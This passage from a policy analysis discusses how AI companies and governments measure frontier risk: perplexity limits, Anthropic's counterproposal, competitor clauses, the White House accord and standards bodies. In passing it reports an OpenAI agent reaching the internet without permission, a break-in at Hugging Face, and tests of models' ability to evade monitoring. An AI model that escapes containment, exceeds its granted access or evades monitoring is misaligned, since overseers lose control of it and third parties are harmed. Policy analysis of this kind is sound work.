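The verdict does not depend much on the exact baseline. The authors read the scores from a chart in a PDF and used only two models for the normal rate, although their method calls for a trend line. The system card for Claude Opus 4.7 gives Anthropic's earlier trend as about 13.6 points a year, which would raise the ratio to 3.2, still between two and five. The extra progress would still be less than a year.

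Release dates could matter more. If Anthropic had released the same model 134 days later, the measured rate would have halved and the ratio would have fallen to 1.33, below even Anthropic's threshold. The paper acknowledges that a company could delay a release to lower its ratio, and suggests that outside auditors might need to observe models earlier.

Under Anthropic's wording, progress at twice the normal rate counts only if it is plausible that automation caused much of the increase. More computing power or staff could also double the rate. Anterola and colleagues suggest checking for changes in those inputs, but they also argue that very rapid progress deserves attention whatever its cause, because it makes other dangers arrive sooner.

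Outsiders have struggled to get the evidence they would need to identify the cause. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators unusually broad access but then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers could not check much of the reasoning. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing the share of AI research done by AI, how well people oversee the company's agents and how the company divides its computing power. The first measure would bear directly on the cause, although companies would have to agree on what counts as research.

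### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that companies should compare their models by a simpler common measure, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. To measure its perplexity, testers give it new text and record the probability it assigned to each actual next token. They then average the negative logarithms of these probabilities to get the model's loss, or log-perplexity. Lower is better. A model that always gave the correct token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, because it would be as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

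Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that OpenAI's published figures, which go back to GPT-3.5, measure how well its models predict computer code. GPT-4o scored about 0.90. Pachocki expects models to gain further "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what those capabilities will be. If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, a drop from 0.90 to that range would raise the typical probability of the correct token from about 40% to 50%.

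Pachocki wants companies to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. No company would cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, supported the idea of limits a week later.

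Perplexity has an advantage over the compute thresholds in law because it measures the result of pretraining instead of the amount of computation. A company that trained an equally good model with a tenth of the computation would get the same perplexity. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a METR researcher making a similar point in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

But the numbers are hard to compare across companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 900. If one company divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their models score 0.90 and 0.69 per token, and the second appears to have entered Pachocki's window. Companies could fix this by dividing the total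 loss by the number of characters instead, and OpenAI employees replied that this would be easy. The companies would also have to test their models on the same text and keep it out of the training data.

Companies could also manipulate the score. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that a developer could surely build a very capable model that never used the letter Z and so did badly on any token containing it. Because the loss is an average of logarithms, a few terrible predictions can raise it sharply even when most are good. If a model gave the correct token a 50% chance 98% of the time and a one-in-a-million chance otherwise, its loss would be about 0.96. It would look worse than GPT-4o, although nearly all its predictions would be good enough for Pachocki's window. Larsen and colleagues still consider a perplexity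 limit worthwhile, but weaker than other ways of slowing development.

A model can also have lower perplexity than a more accurate one because it is more confident, as *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows. For example, two models might answer ten questions with two possible answers each. The first gives the right answer a 55% chance every time, so its top choice is always correct. The second gives the right answer a 95% chance on nine questions and 40% on the last, so it gets one wrong. Yet the second model has much lower perplexity, about 1.15 compared with 1.82.

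### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve, welcomed the idea of shared measures and called loss "an excellent research tool". But he argued that basing a limit on loss would have three drawbacks. Loss does not capture gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and use tools. Companies can change their loss figure by adjusting how they train or test a model. And a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

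The first drawback is the most serious, and good evidence supports it. The table uses figures from Kaplan's post, as summarised in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

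GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their capability scores differ by 22 points. At the normal rate used in the Mythos calculation, 22 points equal about 16 months of progress, and a perplexity limit would have missed nearly all of it. Such a limit would also have ranked GPT-4.5 as more advanced than o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Mowshowitz notes that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, even though the models improved enormously.

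Supporters of the proposal can reply that pretraining has started to improve quickly again, and that Pachocki suggested using other measurements as well. Pachocki also listed advances outside pretraining among the proposal's difficulties. These points support including perplexity in a set of measures, but not using it alone. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reports Anthropic's further concern that companies held back by a limit could use the time to find better training methods, and might then advance rapidly once it was lifted.

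Kaplan would instead combine measures of a model's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This covers more of the danger but brings back some of the difficulties with thresholds. Companies would have to agree on how to test for evasion and how to separate AI's contribution to research from other factors, and scores on capability indexes depend on which benchmarks are included.

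Perplexity could not replace separate tests for cyberattacks and biological weapons either. Two models that predict text equally well may differ greatly in how much they know about viruses or how well they can attack a network. A limit on perplexity would be more like a compute threshold, since it could identify models that need more scrutiny without showing what is dangerous about them.

Companies would also have to define the milestone that lets them go past a limit. Pachocki's example is a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Two companies could agree on an exact perplexity limit and still disagree about whether a new monitoring method was good enough to let them go past that limit.

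## Coordination between companies and governments

The proposals for common minimums and perplexity limits assume that AI companies would be safer if they measured danger in the same way. The argument for this has three premises:

- One company's safeguards protect the public less if its rivals lack them.
- Companies will match their rivals' safeguards only if they can compare them with their own.
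- They cannot make that comparison while each company defines its terms differently.

If all three premises were true, the differences between company policies would themselves be dangerous, and governments would have good reason to settle the terms. Each premise is partly true, but the third is weaker than it looks.

### When a rival's safeguards matter

Google DeepMind says in its framework that certain safeguards would reduce the risk to society only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection, so it presents them as recommendations for the whole industry.

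The argument for coordination is most convincing for misuse. Suppose two companies sell models that are equally good at writing malware, and 100 criminal gangs want help. If one company blocks every gang and the other blocks none, all 100 can still use the second model, so the first company's filters prevent no misuse. Strong security around one model's weights also does little to prevent misuse if thieves can steal a similar model elsewhere or download one that a rival has published.

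The filters help more if the first company's model is much better than its rival's, because the gangs then have to use the weaker one. Even a temporary lead of, say, six months can help, because it gives defenders time to repair their software before the rival catches up. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to give its partners that kind of head start.

The premise is much weaker for accidents. Suppose two companies each have an independent 10% chance of losing control of a model during testing in a given year. The chance of at least one accident is 19%. If one company cuts its own chance to 1% while its rival's stays at 10%, the total falls to about 11%. A rival's carelessness is therefore a poor reason for weak containment. OpenAI could have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face by containing its own models better, even if no other company had changed anything.

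### Clauses about competitors

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model "without comparable safeguards". The reasoning is based on marginal risk. Strict safeguards on OpenAI's own model prevent less harm once a dangerous model is available elsewhere. Google DeepMind instead treats this reduced benefit as a reason for other companies to do more.

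The clause drew strong criticism when OpenAI published it. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, told Fortune that "the race to the bottom is speeding up" (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said that competitive pressure governs the company's decisions. Both give too little weight to the clause's conditions, especially the requirement that OpenAI stay more protective than the rival. But the clause lets OpenAI relax its safeguards when a rival is careless without obliging it to tighten them when a rival is careful.

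To use the clause, OpenAI has to decide whether the rival's model would be High or Critical under OpenAI's own definitions. The rival's labels may not help. Anthropic, for example, has no cyber threshold and gave Mythos Preview no cyber rating. OpenAI also has to judge whether the rival's safeguards are comparable, but it can test only those a customer would encounter, such as filters. It could not inspect the rival's security against theft or its rules for internal use.

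In an appendix to its Responsible Scaling Policy that covers competitors, Anthropic commits to delay when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model. Whether a company has a clear lead depends on how it measures the lead. GPT-4.5 was ahead of o3 on pretraining loss but well behind it on capability scores. If those models had come from two different companies, each could have denied being the leader and declined to delay.

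If two companies measure their safeguards differently, both could weaken them while each believes it is more protective than the other. Suppose Company A's filters refuse 95% of dangerous requests and withstand 50 hours of expert attack, while Company B's refuse 90% and withstand 100 hours. Company A measures refusals, concludes that it is ahead, and relaxes its filters until they refuse 91%. Company B measures hours, also concludes that it is ahead, and lets its filters weaken until they withstand 60 hours. Both could say they had followed a rule like OpenAI's. If they had to report both measures, neither could claim a clear advantage as grounds for relaxing its safeguards.

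A company can also keep a model out of the comparison by how it classifies the model. Goldman and Kahn report that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report because it did not consider the model a frontier model. Rivals that wanted to compare GPT-4.1 with their own models had to test it themselves.

### Comparing models without common terms

Companies sometimes end up with similar safeguards without comparing them closely, contrary to the second premise, that they have to compare safeguards before they will match them. In 2025, for example, Anthropic applied stronger biological safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, and OpenAI did the same for GPT-5. OpenAI may have decided independently, but the different wording of the two companies' thresholds did not prevent a similar response.

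Better comparisons could also weaken safeguards. If a company knows how careless its rival is, it knows how far it can relax its own safeguards and still be the more careful of the two. Comparison makes the public safer only if customers, regulators or the companies' own policies reward the more careful company.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has shown that outsiders can use a common test to compare models even when companies don't share common terms. Readers could see from its simulated network attack that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were broadly comparable, without translating either company's policy.

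However, the test could not show what should happen next, or whether Anthropic was right to withhold its model while OpenAI released its own. If a government wants two companies to respond to the same result in the same way, someone has to write a rule requiring a specific action after that result, and it is hard to write such a rule without common terms.

### The White House accord

In September 2026, six companies agreed to work on common standards. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of controls:

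- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports and makes sure the company fixes problems.

These layers specify who should check a company's controls, but not what result would be too dangerous. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and those meetings could eventually produce common definitions. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". It created no new legal requirements, but left open the possibility of later laws or regulations.

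Some reports instead describe a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities." The name appears in Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* and in Londono's (2026) *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The joint commitment Duball describes has the same six signatories and four points as the accord, and it followed the same White House meeting. The two names almost certainly refer to one document, so a count of the industry's commitments should include it only once.

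The accord's supporters disagree about how much it achieved. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that companies were accepting responsibility. Londono considers it a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but one that leaves other questions unanswered. Duball quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who argues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies can reduce the risks.

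The signatories' statement that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", quoted by Deutscher (2026) in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, is in tension with the case for coordination. Deutscher notes that the companies had already adopted several of the practices. Writing them down may still help, since a company that drops a practice would be breaking a public promise, but it does little to make the companies' safeguards more alike.

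### The January deadline

The accord had no dates at first. The administration's AI task force formally adopted its charter in October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, and agreed on a timetable with the companies on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the commitments:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
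|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timeline for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee |

The commitments remain voluntary. The companies agreed to hire auditors a month before the standards are due, so the auditors may have little to check at first except each company's existing policies. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

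The phrase "minimum internal standards" could mean one minimum for all six companies or a separate minimum that each company writes for itself. The word "internal" suggests the second. In that case, all six could meet the January deadline without agreeing on a single definition, and an auditor's approval of two companies would not show that they were equally safe.

The wording on hacking has also shifted. By Mascellino's account, the accord asks companies to ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. The December statement, reported by Reuters in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, instead refers to access in "unexpected ways". The Hugging Face break-in was clearly unintended, but it is less clear that it was unexpected, because an OpenAI team had seen an agent reach the internet without permission about six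 weeks earlier. The drafters may have meant the same thing both times, but an auditor would need to know which word to apply.

The voluntary commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) mostly applied only to models that were "overall more powerful" than those already released, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company therefore had to compare its new model with its rivals' to know whether a commitment applied. A model that was better than GPT-4 at biology but worse at everything else would probably have been exempt, even though it might have been more dangerous.

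### A standards body and government testing

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning a more permanent body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, cites a September report by The Information that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would reportedly set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. The lack of common terms causes the most trouble in these areas.

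The companies modelled the plan on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms on the industry's behalf. But FINRA has powers the new body may lack. US law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to join, the Securities and Exchange Commission approves FINRA's rules, and FINRA can fine or expel its members. The AI companies first wanted federal oversight too, according to The Information, but that version stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Without a legal duty to join, the companies with the weakest safeguards could stay out, and they are the ones that matter most to the coordination argument.

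The US government has its own review process for frontier models, though outsiders know little about it. In late July, Hess (2026) reported in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that a voluntary framework for evaluating models before release was nearly final. It was still unclear how the review would work, which models would count as frontier, and whether the process was really voluntary. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) objected to a confidential process and urged Trump to publish the framework, which supports an executive order of 2 June.

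There are good reasons to keep some tests secret. A company that knows the exact questions can train its model to answer them, and a detailed biological test might teach an attacker something. But the definition of a frontier model reveals very little. A definition that only the government and a few companies can read may help them coordinate, but other developers can't adopt it and the public can't tell whether a company followed it.

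Outsiders can use AISI's work more easily because AISI publishes many of its results. In late 2024, AISI and its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Joint testing helps establish common terms because two governments have to agree on what they are measuring before they can report a joint result. However, AISI is not a regulator and cannot order a company to act on its findings.

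| Effort | What it could settle | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Standards for internal controls | Signed by six companies, voluntary, with the first standards due by 31 January |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Tests before release, incident reports and certification of auditors | A reported plan, with enforcement powers not yet set out |
| US review before release | Which models count as frontier and how to test them | Voluntary, with a framework that was still confidential in September |
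| AISI testing | Comparable results for different companies' models | Under way, with no power to impose safeguards |

A rule that six American companies write for themselves would not provide what other governments and OpenAI's Sam Altman have asked for. Stan notes that 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI in September, and that Altman asked the UN Security Council for national and international standards a day later.

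### "Super Intelligence"

The US government has also standardised a term without settling what it means. On the day of the accord, Trump signed an order to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The new term is now preferred in official documents and communications, according to Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Trump asked Congress to write the term into law, but the legal definition of AI did not change.

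Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human ability. Under the order, the term covers ordinary systems too, so a federal report on a "Super Intelligence incident" could concern a chatbot that gave someone the wrong tax form. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) had to explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that the accord's title refers to AI in general. The order has little direct legal effect, but it makes American documents harder to compare with those of other governments. It could also cause confusion if companies agree on limits for superintelligence in the older sense.

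### A hazard scale and acceptable risk

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, published in November 2026, calls for a common hazard scale. The nuclear industry's accident scale has seven levels, each roughly ten times as severe as the one below. It lets people see that Fukushima, at level 7, was far worse than Three Mile Island, at level 5, without knowing how either reactor worked. A similar scale for AI could replace OpenAI's Critical, Amazon's critical and Anthropic's CB-2 with levels that mean the same thing for every company.

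A similar scale for AI would be much harder to build, because the nuclear scale rates events that have already happened. Inspectors can estimate how much radiation escaped, but someone rating an AI model before release has to estimate harm that may never occur. The scale would also need to define "hazard", which the OECD uses for a kind of event and ISO's safety standards use for a potential source of harm. A dangerous model on a secure server would be a hazard in ISO's sense but not the OECD's.

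A shared scale would probably have to start with cyberattacks, where several organisations could run the same tests. It should also rate what a model can do separately from how well its developer protects it. For example, the public version of GPT-6 Astra is far less useful for writing exploits than the version for verified defenders, so one number for both versions would be misleading.

In *Guardrails for growth*, a UK House of Commons committee called for definitions of AI harms and acceptable risks. Deciding how much risk is acceptable is a political choice. A government could decide that a one in 10,000 chance per year of a thousand deaths is too high, even if no one can yet measure whether a particular model exceeds that limit. Companies would then have a common limit to compare their estimates against, and they could no longer choose how much risk the public should accept.

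### The case for waiting

Measurement may be too immature for common standards. Anthropic dropped its fixed tests because they became outdated, and nobody has yet built a good common test for biological weapons. Rules also become outdated quickly. Duball reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson considered the AI principles in an earlier congressional report "obsolete", partly because the technology had advanced.

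This is a strong argument against fixing a test for years, but waiting also has drawbacks. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped assessing its models before release for their ability to persuade and manipulate people, and said it would rely on its terms of use and monitoring instead. One safety researcher told Goldman and Kahn that this was reasonable because persuasion is hard to evaluate in advance. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit, said it would be a troubling pattern if companies downgraded risks just as their models came close to posing them.

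Three months later, the EU Code of Practice put harmful manipulation back on OpenAI's agenda by including it in the Code's common list of dangers, though the company still has no measurable tiers for it. Agreeing on which dangers to examine therefore seems useful well before anyone agrees on how to measure them.

Another objection is that common standards would end useful experiments. Suppose five companies use different tests on similar models, and each test has an independent 30% chance of missing a certain danger. If the companies share their results, the chance that all five miss it is about 0.24%, compared with 30% if they all use the same test. Real tests overlap, so the difference would be smaller, but a single test would still give every company the same blind spots. One remedy is to require a common test and encourage companies to keep their own. This costs more, and a busy safety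 team may gradually stop running the optional ones.

Established companies may also define terms in ways that suit them. Three of the largest developers are planning the Standards Authority, and Google can afford auditors and board committees much more easily than a start-up. The definition of a frontier model, or the choice of an approved test, could decide which competitors face these costs. Government oversight and a larger role for customers would each reduce this problem. Deutscher points to an audit framework from the start-up AIUC, which took advice from AI companies and from more than 250 executives at large American firms.

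The most worrying objection is that a minimum standard can become a maximum, and there is some evidence of this in New York. When the state adopted California's definitions, it also dropped its ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. Industry opposed the original law, so the change might have happened anyway, but harmonisation gave legislators a respectable reason to choose the weaker text.

A company could also lower its safeguards to the agreed minimum and describe itself as fully compliant. But companies can already lower their safeguards in response to a rival, and under OpenAI's clause, how far OpenAI can lower its own depends partly on how careless the rival is. A binding minimum would limit that decline, provided it also applied to the rival.
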